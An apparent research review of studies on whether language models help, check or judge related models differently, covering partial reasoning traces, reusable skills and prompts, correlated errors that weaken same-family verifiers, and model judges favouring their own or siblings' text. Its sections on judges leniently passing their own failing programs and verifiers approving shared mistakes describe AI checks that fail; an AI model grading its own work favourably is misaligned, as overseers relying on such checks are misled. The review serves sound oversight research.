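Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) ran a much larger experiment with partial traces in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 reasoning models on three benchmarks: MATH (5,000 competition problems), GPQA (448 graduate-level science questions) and LSAT (1,585 logic questions from the American law school admission test). Two small models, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, read longer and longer openings of the correct traces. After each opening, the small model could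 write up to 1,024 tokens before it had to answer.

Their main score, *first-order transfer utility*, is the receiver's accuracy averaged over these openings. A trace scores well if it becomes useful early. The score does not subtract the receiver's unaided accuracy, but this doesn't affect how producers rank on a shared set of questions, because the unaided accuracy is the same for all of them.

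The most accurate producers were often not the most useful. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy of the twelve, at 81%, but ranked eleventh in usefulness. Across producers and benchmarks, accuracy and usefulness were correlated at −0.39. To correct for producer quality, $a(p)$, an evaluator therefore has to estimate it from the receivers' results rather than from each producer's own accuracy.

Roytburg and colleagues also checked for leaked answers. When their detectors found a stated answer, it came at a median of 87% to 89% of the way through the trace. In 10% to 16% of correct traces, the answer appeared in the first half. The researchers then recalculated the scores using only openings in which the detectors had found no answer. They compared the old and new rankings using Spearman's ρ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical. The rankings were similar on LSAT (0.92)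 and MATH (0.87) and less so on GPQA (0.61).

Stated answers accounted for much of the high ranking of Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When only "answer-free" openings were used, it fell from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA. Some of these openings still contained answers that the detectors had missed. In a hand-labelled sample, the MATH detector found 74% of the stated answers.

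Traces with wrong answers give another check on copying. Roytburg and colleagues found that producers whose correct traces helped most also tended to write the wrong traces from which receivers most often recovered the right answer, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.81. If these producers had scored well only because their answers were easy to copy, their wrong traces should have been especially harmful. Receivers' overall accuracy was still about 33 points lower with wrong traces than with correct ones. Evidently a good partial trace gives the receiver something besides its answer, and a relative of the producer might be better able to use it.

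### Do receivers agree on the best producer?

If receivers favour their relatives, they should disagree about which producer is best. Two of the studies seem to contradict each other on how much receivers disagree:

| | Aggarwal and colleagues | Roytburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | 4 | 12 |
| Receivers compared | 7 | 2 (Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B) |
| What the receiver reads | one worked solution | longer and longer openings of a trace |
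| Score | share of errors corrected | accuracy averaged over the openings |
| Spread between producers | 6 points (GSM8K) | 26 points (MATH) |
| Agreement between receivers | Kendall's τ of 0.13 | Spearman's ρ of 0.90 |

The scales of ρ and τ differ, but this explains little of the gap. For normally distributed scores, a ρ of 0.90 corresponds to a τ of about 0.72.

The number of producers matters more. Four producers form only six pairs, so each pair that two receivers order differently lowers τ by 0.33. Twelve producers form 66 pairs, so each such pair lowers it by only 0.03. Some of the four-producer rankings are also based on very few questions. Phi4-14B got only 22 ARC questions wrong on its own, so one question moves its score for a producer by 4.5 points.

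The spread between producers is probably the main reason. On GSM8K, Aggarwal and colleagues' four producers corrected 67%, 70%, 71% and 73% of errors, so effects of about 3 points specific to each pairing would be enough to change their order. With twelve producers spread over 26 points, the same effects would make neighbours swap places but leave the overall order intact.

Another part of the same experiment supports this explanation. Aggarwal and colleagues asked each producer to plant an error in its own solution and measured how often receivers abandoned a correct answer as a result. Here the rates on GSM8K ranged from 15% to 77% across producers, partly because DeepSeek-R1 often declined to plant the error. The same seven receivers agreed much more closely about the four producers, with a τ of 0.60.

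All four producers saw the same worked example with numbered steps, which probably made their solutions look alike and may have narrowed the spread between the correct ones. The twelve producers in the larger study wrote in their own ways, with average lengths from 686 to 5,716 tokens. Longer traces scored higher (correlation 0.68), so the receivers' agreement partly reflects a shared benefit from longer traces.

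Neither Phi-3-Mini nor Llama-3.2-1B has an obvious relative among the twelve producers, so the correlation of 0.90 between them can't show whether models related to the producers would agree with them. It does suggest that effects specific to unrelated pairs are fairly small compared with the differences between these producers.

Five of the 28 pairs in Aggarwal and colleagues' grid are related: Gemma3-27B with Gemma2-2B and with Gemma3-12B, Llama3.1-8B with Llama3.2-3B and with Llama3.1-70B, and Phi4-Reasoning with Phi4-14B. The paper's tables give only averages for each producer and each receiver, but the researchers have released their data, so the scores for individual pairs should be recoverable.

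The averages show that some of these pairs could not reveal an advantage on GSM8K. Llama3.1-70B corrected 99.2% of its errors on average over the four producers. Even if Llama3.1-8B's solutions had corrected all of them, the other three producers would have averaged 98.9%, a lead of only 1.1 points. Phi4-14B, at about 99%, had almost as little room for a lead. The two Gemma pairs and Llama3.2-3B are more promising.

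The producer averages on ARC need particular care. The spread between producers is 17 points in the paper's text but 10 in its table. The table seems to pool wrong answers across receivers, because weighting each receiver by its number of errors reproduces the table's overall level on all four benchmarks. Gemma3-12B supplied 707 of the 1,418 errors on ARC, so about half of every producer's average comes from that one receiver. Gemma3-12B probably failed mostly on answer format, and it has a relative among the producers.

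It is also unclear whether the receivers could copy the final answer. On GSM8K, Falcon3-10B reached the same answer as the producer on 97% of the 1,319 questions, which leaves about 40 disagreements. Yet it failed to correct 51% of its 688 errors, so it was still wrong on about 350 questions that the producer got right. These two figures can't come from the same text and the same grading.

The most likely explanation is that the researchers removed the final answer before they measured corrections, although the paper does not mention this. If they did, the results for the five related pairs are worth calculating, because they would show how related models compare when they can't copy the final answer, which is the easiest form of copying.

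### A Qwen receiver and its relatives

The one usable estimate of a family advantage is in an appendix to a paper by Roytburg and colleagues. They worried that a Qwen receiver might favour Qwen producers because it could continue a relative's trace more naturally. To check, they took each producer's score with Qwen2.5-14B as the receiver and subtracted its score with Phi-3-Mini as the receiver. They then compared the differences for four producers built on Qwen models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B) with those for the other eight.

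| Benchmark | Increase for Qwen producers | Increase for other producers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (151 problems) | 33.2 points | 24.2 points | 9.0 points |
| GPQA (448 questions) | 17.0 points | 13.3 points | 3.7 points |

Producer quality and receiver ability cancel in the last column, as they do in $F$. The formula for $F$ also divides by two, which is unnecessary here because only the Qwen producers read by the Qwen receiver are relatives.

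With Qwen2.5-14B as the receiver, the Qwen producers rose by an average of two places in the ranking of twelve producers on MATH, one place on GPQA and half a place on LSAT. (The appendix text attributes these rises to a Qwen3 receiver, but the table names Qwen2.5-14B.) The best and worst producers for this receiver were 25 points apart on MATH and 17 on GPQA. An advantage of this size could reorder producers of similar quality but would not move a poor one to the top.

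These relatives are also fairly distant. No producer in the Qwen group has 14 billion parameters, so none started from the same weights as the receiver. They share a developer with it, or have a parent model from the same developer, and probably share much of its pretraining data. Closer relatives might show a larger advantage.

The 9 points on MATH are probably too high because of a ceiling effect. The best producer already brought Phi-3-Mini to 75% on these problems, so the model's accuracy with that producer could rise by at most 25 points, less than the Qwen group's average of 33. On the full MATH benchmark, the three most useful producers all belong to the comparison group, so a ceiling would limit their gains most. GPQA has more room, since no producer brought Qwen2.5-14B above 84%, so the 3.7 points there seem more trustworthy.

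The way the researchers sorted the producers has the opposite effect. NVIDIA built OpenReasoning-32B on a Qwen2.5 model, but the researchers counted it as one of the eight other producers. If it has the same family advantage as the Qwen group, a true advantage of 4.2 points on GPQA would appear as 3.7.

The greatest weakness is that the results depend on one Qwen receiver and one receiver from outside the family. The differences between the two groups of producers are statistically significant (p = 0.008 on MATH and 0.028 on GPQA), but those tests don't show whether a second Qwen receiver would behave the same way. Qwen2.5-14B is also nearly four times the size of Phi-3-Mini, so the Qwen producers might simply suit larger receivers.

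A third receiver, Llama-3.3-70B, provides a partial check. On MATH, its ranking of the producers correlated more strongly with Phi-3-Mini's (0.92) than Qwen2.5-14B's did (0.83), as a family advantage would predict. On GPQA, both correlations were 0.81, so switching from Phi-3-Mini to an unrelated receiver changed the order as much as switching to Qwen2.5-14B. A better check would be to repeat the subtraction with Llama-3.3-70B in place of Qwen2.5-14B. If the Qwen producers still gained extra, kinship could not be the reason.

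The share of the gain that comes from family is harder to estimate because it depends on the receiver's unaided accuracy. On the MATH problems, Qwen2.5-14B scored only 4.9 points above the average of Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B without help, which is suspiciously low for a model several times their size. If its unaided score is too low, that would inflate the gain and make the family share look too small.

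Roytburg and colleagues made this comparison on all the openings, including those that already stated the answer, which probably made the measured family advantage smaller. Repeating the comparison on only the openings that don't state the answer would show by how much, and the researchers have released the traces needed to do this.

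## Experiments with explanations, instructions and critiques

A reasoning trace is specific to one question, whereas the receiver can apply the same explanation or instruction to many. A critique is written about an existing answer. The one experiment that directly measured family advantage for explanations found that it was close to zero. For critiques, the advantage may even be negative, because related models tend to make the same mistakes and so miss them in each other's work.

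### Explaining a concept to a relative

In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied how well one language model can put a concept into words for another. The concepts are qualities a reader might look for in a text, such as concise wording in a joke. In an appendix, they tested whether it helps if the two models belong to the same family.

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each wrote messages about the same 52 concepts. Some messages were explanations, and others were "full packets" with a name, a definition, an explanation and a few examples. Nine receiver models (Llama models from 1B to 70B and Qwen2.5 models from 3B to 72B) used these messages to decide which texts showed the concept.

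The researchers compared each receiver's decisions with a consensus of other models. Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had written the target text for that consensus, so the standard did not depend on either family's wording. The score is balanced agreement, the average of agreement on "yes" texts and agreement on "no" texts, so a receiver that always answers "no" gets 0.5. The researchers dropped concepts whose labels were heavily skewed towards "yes" or "no", which left 35, including 25 about humour.

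| | Messages by Llama | Messages by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama receivers | 0.648 | 0.647 |
| Qwen2.5 receivers | 0.695 | 0.700 |

The estimated family advantage is ((0.648 + 0.700) − (0.647 + 0.695))/2 = 0.003, or 0.3 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 0.8 points. Qwen receivers scored about 5 points higher than Llama receivers whichever model wrote the message, and the two writers were almost equally good.

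A null result is informative only if the experiment could have found an effect. The scores did respond to the messages' content, since a full packet beat the bare name of the concept by 2.6 points. The interval's width implies a standard error of about 0.25 points, so the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a family advantage of about 0.7 points, roughly a quarter of the packet's benefit. An advantage as large as the 3.7 points Roytburg and colleagues found for reasoning traces on GPQA would have been easy to detect, although the two scores are not on quite the same scale.

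The result is less reassuring when the family advantage is measured as a share of the gain. If a full packet adds 2.6 points over a name alone, an advantage of 0.8 points would be almost a third of that gain. Among receivers of 7B and above, where the packet added 5.9 points, the same advantage would be about 14%. The data are consistent with a family share of zero, but they don't rule out 10%.

The small receivers could bias the estimate in either direction. The three smallest did 1 point better with Llama's messages whatever their own family, which the researchers attribute to readability. If the nine receivers are the same as in another of the paper's experiments, two of these three are Llama models, and easier wording alone would add about 0.15 points to the estimate, half of the total. But models with 3B parameters or fewer could barely apply even mechanical rules in the researchers'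 other tests. If a third of the receivers could make little use of any message, the average would understate any advantage among the rest by about a third.

With only two families, the interval also can't account for quirks of these particular models. Because the score rewards agreement with other models, a receiver would lose points if a relative's explanation led it to a better reading than the consensus.

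Short messages might give a different result. Spangher and colleagues found that models in one family needed only the names of some concepts, while models in another still needed the definitions, as with the competition trick described earlier. Explanations and full packets supply much of the missing background, so they are probably the least likely to show a family advantage.

### Who writes the prompt and who runs it

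Several studies of *skills*, which are written instructions that a model can reuse for similar tasks, have swapped which model writes the skills and which uses them. *Work2Skill* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Each model wrote a set of skills for 64 computer tasks and then worked with both sets.

GPT-5.5's skills led to higher success rates for both receivers. The lead was 9.38 points when GPT-5.5 did the tasks and smaller when Qwen3.5-9B did them. The family advantage is half the difference between the two leads, so it is between 0 and 4.7 points. Each "family" here has only one member, so this is strictly an advantage for a model's own text. The evidence is weak because 9.38 points is only six tasks. GPT-5.5 may also be better at using good instructions from any author, which would produce the same pattern.

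In *SkillCraft* (2026), Claude, Gemini, GLM and Minimax each wrote a set of skills, and all four models then used every set on eight hard tasks. With Claude's skills, every model succeeded on every task. This is good evidence that Claude wrote useful skills, but because every model scored 100%, Claude could not do better than the others with its own skills. With eight tasks, one extra failure would also change a score by 12.5 points.

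*SkillMentor* (2026) has a much larger table that tests skills developed with each of eight models on all eight. In every pairing, the receiving model did better than it did without skills. Skills developed with a weaker model often worked nearly as well for a stronger one as the stronger model's own, and sometimes better. Weaker models always did worse with skills developed with a stronger model than with their own. The analysis sorts pairs by strength, not family, but it suggests that if the models in a family are also similar in strength, part of an apparent family advantage could come from a match in difficulty.

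Some evidence also suggests that models don't do best with their own instructions. In *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), models read three example questions from a task, wrote a strategy for each and turned the strategies into one instruction for the whole task. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 3.5 points with its own instructions, 4.6 points with a Mistral model's and 5.6 points with a Gemini model's. The tests used 25 questions from each of 23 reasoning tasks, so the gap between Gemini's instructions and GPT-4o's own is about 12 questions out of 575. Gemini may also just write better instructions in general, which results from a single receiving model can't rule out.

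*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) moved prompts for chess puzzles between models. Of 49 pairings of one model's prompt with another model, 31 raised the receiving model's accuracy above its starting level, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. One prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%. Models can clearly use content in other models' prompts, but a failure rate of about one in three is high for prompts that an optimizer has supposedly improved.

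### Prompts tuned to one receiver

Some results look like a large family advantage but have a simpler explanation. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), researchers optimized prompts for correcting grammar separately for Qwen3-8B and for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The gains were largest when a prompt ran on the model used to tune it. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 50.7 to 52.3 with its own prompt and fell to 23.6 with the one tuned for Google's Gemini. (The score combines how many corrections are right with how many errors the model finds, and gives more weight to the first. With the Gemini prompt, Qwen3-8B found far fewer errors.)

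The optimization selected each prompt by its results on the target model, so the selected prompt would suit the target even if an unrelated model had written all the candidates. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) shows the same pattern on five reasoning tasks. Prompts optimized on DeepSeek-V3 helped that model most and generally helped Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 less. In a few cases they did worse than the starting prompts.

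*SkillRevise* (2026) shows more clearly how much tuning can matter. Four models attempted 57 tasks that GPT-5.5 had completed with its own skills. Each model worked without a skill, with GPT-5.5's skill, and with a skill revised for the receiver. The last column below divides the number of tasks gained with GPT-5.5's skill by the number gained with the receiver's own.

| Receiver | No skill | GPT-5.5's skill | Skill revised for the receiver | Share of gain that transfers |
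|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 | 33 | 41 | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 | 27 | 38 | 54% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 16 | 19 | 33 | 18% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 6 | 11 | 26 | 25% |

None of the four receivers was made by GPT-5.5's developer, yet the share that transfers ranges from 18% to 68%. A researcher who compared only one relative with one outsider could easily mistake a difference like this for a family advantage. *SkillRevise* attributes the variation to how well each receiver follows GPT-5.5's conventions for using tools and checking results.

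Testing a tuned prompt on a sibling that wasn't used in the tuning would separate the two explanations. Researchers could tune a prompt on Qwen3-8B, then try it on Qwen3-14B and on an equally capable model from another family. They could also run the reverse test, with a prompt tuned on a model from the other family. If the sibling consistently kept more of the gain, the prompt would contain something specific to the family. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* tries its tuned prompts on larger siblings in a later experiment, but it leaves a deeper study of transfer between families to future work.

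### Why shared mistakes weaken a check

Unlike an explainer, a critic or verifier has to find errors, and it adds little if it would have made the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This measure doesn't count two good models as similar merely because both are usually right.

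Their largest dataset contains the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset of 71 models, where every question had three wrong options, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% by chance.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to see which pairs of models agreed most. In the larger dataset, sharing a developer added 6.6 points to a pair's agreement, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. The developer effect was only 2.2 points in the second dataset, which has no consistent information on architecture. In a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well applicants suited jobs, models from the same company also made slightly more similar errors, but the difference could have been due to chance.

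Suppose a solver and a checker each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, and both are wrong on 20. The checker answers each question itself and approves the solver's answer if the two answers match.

Both models are right on 60 questions, so the checker approves 60 correct answers. On the 20 questions both get wrong, it approves a wrong answer whenever both made the same mistake. The regression suggests that an unrelated checker would make the same mistake as the solver about 40% of the time, and so approve about 8 wrong answers. A checker with the same developer and architecture as the solver would do so about 54% of the time, and approve about 11.

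| Checker | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Share of approved answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 60 | 8 | 88% |
| Related | 60 | 11 | 85% |
| Makes the same mistake on every shared failure | 60 | 20 | 75% |

Without a check, 70% of the solver's answers are correct, so the unrelated checker adds about 18 points and the related one about 14.5, even though both are equally capable. The example probably understates the disadvantage of using a related checker, because it assumes that a related checker gets no more of the solver's failed questions wrong than an unrelated one does. A checker that always repeated the solver's answers would approve all of them, leaving accuracy at 70%.

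A checker from another developer may still make the same errors, because more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had no known connection. According to the regression, two unrelated models that are each two standard deviations more accurate than average agree about 15 points more often than an average unrelated pair. A shared developer and architecture together have about the same effect.

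Developer labels can also fail to show that two models are closely related. In the second dataset, Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Either model would have been almost useless as a check on the other.

### Verifiers from the same family

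Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this directly with 37 models and nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic puzzles and factual knowledge. One model solved a problem, and a verifier reasoned about the solution before labelling it correct or incorrect. The verifier was the solver itself, another model from its family, or a model from a different family.

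The main score, *verifier gain*, assumes that the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer:

$$\text{verifier gain} = \text{share of accepted answers that are correct} - \text{solver's accuracy}$$

It is a kind of usefulness score in which the verifier's message is a single yes or no. The formula describes the result after unlimited attempts, but it predicted the improvement well in real trials with up to ten attempts.

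Gains were smallest when models checked their own work, slightly larger when they checked a relative's work, and largest when they checked work from another family. More accurate models were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or their relatives, but slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from other families.

Lu and colleagues also measured similarity without family labels. They converted solutions by 12 models into vectors of their meaning and calculated how close each pair of models was. The more similar a verifier's own solutions were to the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. This held for the 24 pairs within families and the 108 pairs between families. For pairs between families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose.

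The comparison of gains is weaker evidence than it looks, because a verifier has less room to improve on a strong solver. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, regardless of which model wrote them. If the solver is right half the time, 75% of accepted answers are correct, a gain of 25 points. If the solver is right 90% of the time, 96.4% of accepted answers are correct, a gain of only 6.4 points.

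Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the families with the least to gain from checking themselves, were also among the best solvers. When a strong Qwen3 model checks other families, many of the solvers are weaker and leave more errors to catch. The model could then show a larger gain on other families than on its own even without a shared blind spot.

I find the rates at which verifiers accept wrong answers more convincing, because they don't have this arithmetic problem. They are still imperfect, since a strong solver's remaining errors are often on hard questions, where any verifier would struggle. Removing the effects of solver and verifier quality from the 12-by-12 grid, as in a usefulness table, would give a much better estimate of the effect of family.

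The family labels could make the effect look too small. Lu and colleagues count a base model and its post-trained version as different families. Their DeepSeek models have at most 72 billion parameters, so they must be the smaller R1 models built on Qwen and Llama weights. Some "cross-family" pairs are therefore close relatives. If models are worse at verifying their relatives, these pairs lower the cross-family group's average gain.

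Training models to reason improved Qwen3's accuracy as a solver by 35.4 points on average and Qwen2.5's by 8.2. In both families, it also made models more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but increased the gains they provided when verifying other families' answers.

One possible reason is that reasoning models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama3 and Qwen2.5. The errors that remain after this checking are mostly ones the solver can't detect, and a model from the same family may well miss them too.

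### When a related critic helps

In *Prompt Codebooks* (2026), a critic gives feedback on parts of a prompt to improve the results of Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's average score over six benchmarks was 49.4 with a trainable critic based on the same model and 46.6 with a trainable Qwen3-8B critic.

The 2.9-point difference favours the relative, unlike the verification results. Perhaps a model writes advice that its own copy can follow more easily, and this outweighs any shared blind spots. But the experiment has only one receiver, so the Llama critic may simply have been better at this job or easier to train.

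In the same experiment, a developer choosing a critic would have gained more from training and size than from a shared family. Without training, the Llama-3.1-8B critic scored 45.0, below the trained Qwen critic. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B, also a relative, scored 39.9.

### Errors under another name

Models often miss errors in their own text that they would catch in someone else's. Much of this effect comes from where the text appears, although it resembles an extreme case of a family blind spot. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, keeping the wording and the question the same.

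Tsui's "blind spot" is the share of a model's corrections that are lost when the error moves from the user's message to the model's own reply. If a model corrects 80% of errors from the user and 28% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were able to make most of the corrections they had missed.

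The tested models had not written these errors. GPT-4.1 wrote them for one of the three sets of questions, and another set used flawed solutions from other language models. The experiment therefore changes a text's apparent source but not its real author, and Tsui limits the claim to the role a text has in the conversation. A checker normally receives a relative's answer as part of the prompt, like a user's message, so this particular blind spot should not affect how it checks that answer.

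Tsui's test of errors that models had actually made is more relevant to families. Relabelling the errors as a user's text led to a few more corrections, but the models still caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Some of the errors they missed probably reflect gaps in knowledge, which a sibling trained on much the same data could easily share.

*RealCritic* (2025) had models critique and correct their own answers and answers from other sources. The models fixed far more of the errors in the outside answers, improving results by 30% to 45% on basic science and arithmetic questions. They also changed more of the correct outside answers to wrong ones, so counting only the repaired errors overstates the benefit.

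The two sets of wrong answers also differ in difficulty. A model's own errors come from questions it has already failed, but it might have answered many of the questions in the other set correctly. A fair test of family effects would mix one solver's wrong answers with correct ones and give them to two equally accurate checkers, one from the solver's family and one from another. Repeating this with a solver from the second family would show whether each checker misses more errors from the solver in its own family.

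## Experiments with model judges: familiarity and self-recognition

A judge experiment can show whether models rate their relatives' writing higher, but not whether that writing helps them perform a task. For example, *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) used model judges to choose the more constructive of two pieces of feedback on a story, but nobody revised the stories to see which feedback improved them more. A model's preference for a relative's feedback might overstate or understate how much more that feedback helps it.

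Judge studies still matter for the family question because researchers can use them to look for causes. Many judges can grade exactly the same text, and an open-weight judge also gives a probability for every token it reads, so researchers can compare two explanations. Under the *familiarity* explanation, a judge gives higher marks to text that is predictable to it, including its relatives' text. Under the *self-recognition* explanation, a judge favours a text because it identifies the text as its own or mistakes a sibling's text for its own.

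### Four families judging one another

Awuni and colleagues collected answers to 194 open-ended prompts from Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, which is made by the Chinese company 01.AI. A judge from each family compared every pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. With six pairs per prompt, two orders and four judges, this gave 9,312 judgements. To keep judges from scoring their own text, the study used a different model from the same family as the judge, so the Llama judge was not the Llama model that wrote the answers.

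In the table below, support is the share of comparisons that a family's answers won, counting each tie as half a win. The naive lift compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three families. The corrected lift compares different judges' support for the same answers, as explained earlier.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Naive lift | Corrected lift |
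|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16.0 points | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | about 6 points | 3.4 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | about 6 points | 8.4 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 points | 7.6 points |

The naive lift mostly measures which family wrote the best answers, and its correlation with answer quality is 0.95. It makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased, but after the correction both have the same lift. The corrected lift averages 6.7 points over the four families, with an interval from 5.3 to 8.4.

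The correction removes quality that all the judges can see, but not quality that only the related judge notices, so Awuni and colleagues also used human labels. Two researchers compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, and agreed on 266. On the pairs that could be matched to the judges' verdicts, being related to the writer multiplied a judge's odds of favouring an answer by about 1.45. Adding the human verdict to the analysis barely changed that figure, to 1.47. If related judges had been noticing real merits that people also see, the figure should have fallen. However, the human labels are noisy, and the two researchers probably missed some merits too.

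The size of the lift is less certain than its direction. In 55.4% of cases a judge changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped, and the analysis counts these cases as ties. This prevents bias from judges that prefer whichever answer comes first, but it also discards any family preference in those cases. Among the consistent verdicts the lift was 21.1 points, but this figure is hard to interpret because those verdicts come disproportionately from some judges, such as Qwen, and from some pairs of answers.

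The average lift also depends on which judges are on the panel. Removing the Qwen judge lowers it to 3.7 points, while removing any other single judge raises it to between 7.1 and 9.1. Awuni and colleagues tried 72 versions of the analysis with different judges, prompts and rules for ties. The lift was positive in all of them, ranging from 3.9 to 23.1 points.

A replication may provide some evidence about self-recognition. In the main run, the large model from each family judged the answers. In the replication, the smaller models judged the same answers at higher numerical precision, and the lift was 6.6 points. The smaller models presumably wrote those answers, since the large judges were not supposed to read their own text. If so, the smaller models were reading their own text in the replication, yet they showed no more preference than the large models had.

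### Does predictable text get higher marks?

For each answer, Awuni and colleagues recorded the judge's average log-probability per token over the first 400 characters. It was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others, which correspond to probabilities of about 50% and 25% for a typical token.

The judges also tended to favour whichever answer they found more predictable. When the researchers added the difference in predictability to their statistical model, the coefficient for being related fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant.

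Related models may share preferences as well as wording, so familiarity does not necessarily cause 61% of family preference. Suppose two Qwen models have learned to end medical answers with a warning to see a doctor. The warning will be predictable to a Qwen judge, which may also score it higher because its training rewarded such warnings. Controlling for predictability would then remove much of the family coefficient even if predictability had no effect on the scores.

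The percentage itself is also unreliable. In a model of log-odds, adding a predictor can change the other coefficients even when it is unrelated to the other predictors. This usually pushes the coefficients away from zero, so it probably doesn't explain the drop, but it does mean that the percentage can't be read as the share of the effect that familiarity explains. The remaining 39% doesn't prove that a second cause exists either. The first 400 characters are an imperfect measure of how familiar a whole answer is, and a better measure might reduce the coefficient further.

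An experiment would have to change an answer's predictability while keeping its quality the same. Awuni and colleagues recommend this test but did not run it.

### Recognising one's own text

The idea that recognition drives self-preference goes back to a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. According to the summary in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), the study found that judges' self-preference was correlated with their ability to identify their own outputs. The correlation doesn't establish that recognition causes self-preference, because judges that are good at spotting their own text may also differ in other ways.

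Pombal and colleagues studied the question at the level of individual outputs, using 12 models from five families as both writers and judges. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a judge read a program and decided whether it would pass a given test. Running the program gives the true answer, so the judge's decision can be checked without relying on human or model opinions of quality.

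Their measure of self-preference is the share of tests a judge wrongly passes among those its own programs fail, divided by the same share for unrelated models' programs. If these shares are 30% and 20%, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A second version replaces the judge's own programs with those of its siblings. On LiveCodeBench, this family ratio was above 1 for 11 of the 12 judges.

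GPT-5 had a self-preference ratio of 20, which greatly overstates its bias. Like the naive lift, the ratio keeps the judge fixed and compares writers. GPT-5 is a strong programmer, so its failures are probably subtle and any judge might miss them. A majority vote of five judges from different families had a ratio of 4.2 for GPT-5's programs. Dividing 20 by 4.2 gives about 4.8, a rough estimate of how much more GPT-5 favours its own programs than the panel does. This estimate is probably a little low, because GPT-5 is one of the five judges.

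The same division reveals a bias in a judge that looked fair. Gemma 3 27B had a ratio of 1.03 for its own programs, but the panel's ratio for them was only 0.41, presumably because their errors were obvious. The Gemma judge was therefore about two and a half times as lenient toward its own programs as the panel was.

Pombal and colleagues asked the nine open-weight judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for programs that a judge correctly recognised as its own and 0.72 for programs that it had written but failed to recognise. Judges were therefore stricter with their own unrecognised programs than with those of unrelated models.

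If familiarity were the whole cause, the ratio should be 1 among outputs that are equally predictable to the judge. To test this, they sorted all outputs into four groups by how predictable each was to the judge and calculated the ratio within each group. In the most predictable group, it was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench and 1.03 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria. The ratios for the other groups are unreliable because a judge's own outputs rarely fell into them.

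Taken at face value, these results favour recognition on the programming problems. But neither test is clean:

- A judge may claim programs because they look correct. Failed programs that look correct are exactly the ones a judge is likely to pass, so claimed programs would have a higher ratio even if the claim had no influence on the verdict.
- A quarter of all outputs is a wide group. A judge's own outputs probably sit at the predictable end of it, so familiarity could still raise the ratio within the group.
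- Predictability may be one of the cues by which a judge recognises its own text. Recognition would then be a step between familiarity and the verdict, and the two explanations would not be rivals.

Judges will sometimes identify another model's program as their own, and these cases offer a simple check on the first problem. If the judges are also lenient toward those programs, the next step is to see whether unrelated judges miss the same errors. If unrelated judges catch the errors, the mistaken identification explains the leniency better than the program's appearance does.

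### Ranking medical answers without names

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen line, answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. Comparing how different judges rank the same answer controls for its quality and for any general leniency in the judges, as paired comparisons do.

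Judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher, on average, than the seven other judges ranked them. All eight favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the comparison by family, the two related judges ranked their family's answers 1.27 places higher than the six unrelated judges did.

Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the family average of 1.27 could come largely from models favouring their own text, because one of the two related judges wrote the answer. They conclude that their analysis can't show whether a sibling has any preference of its own.

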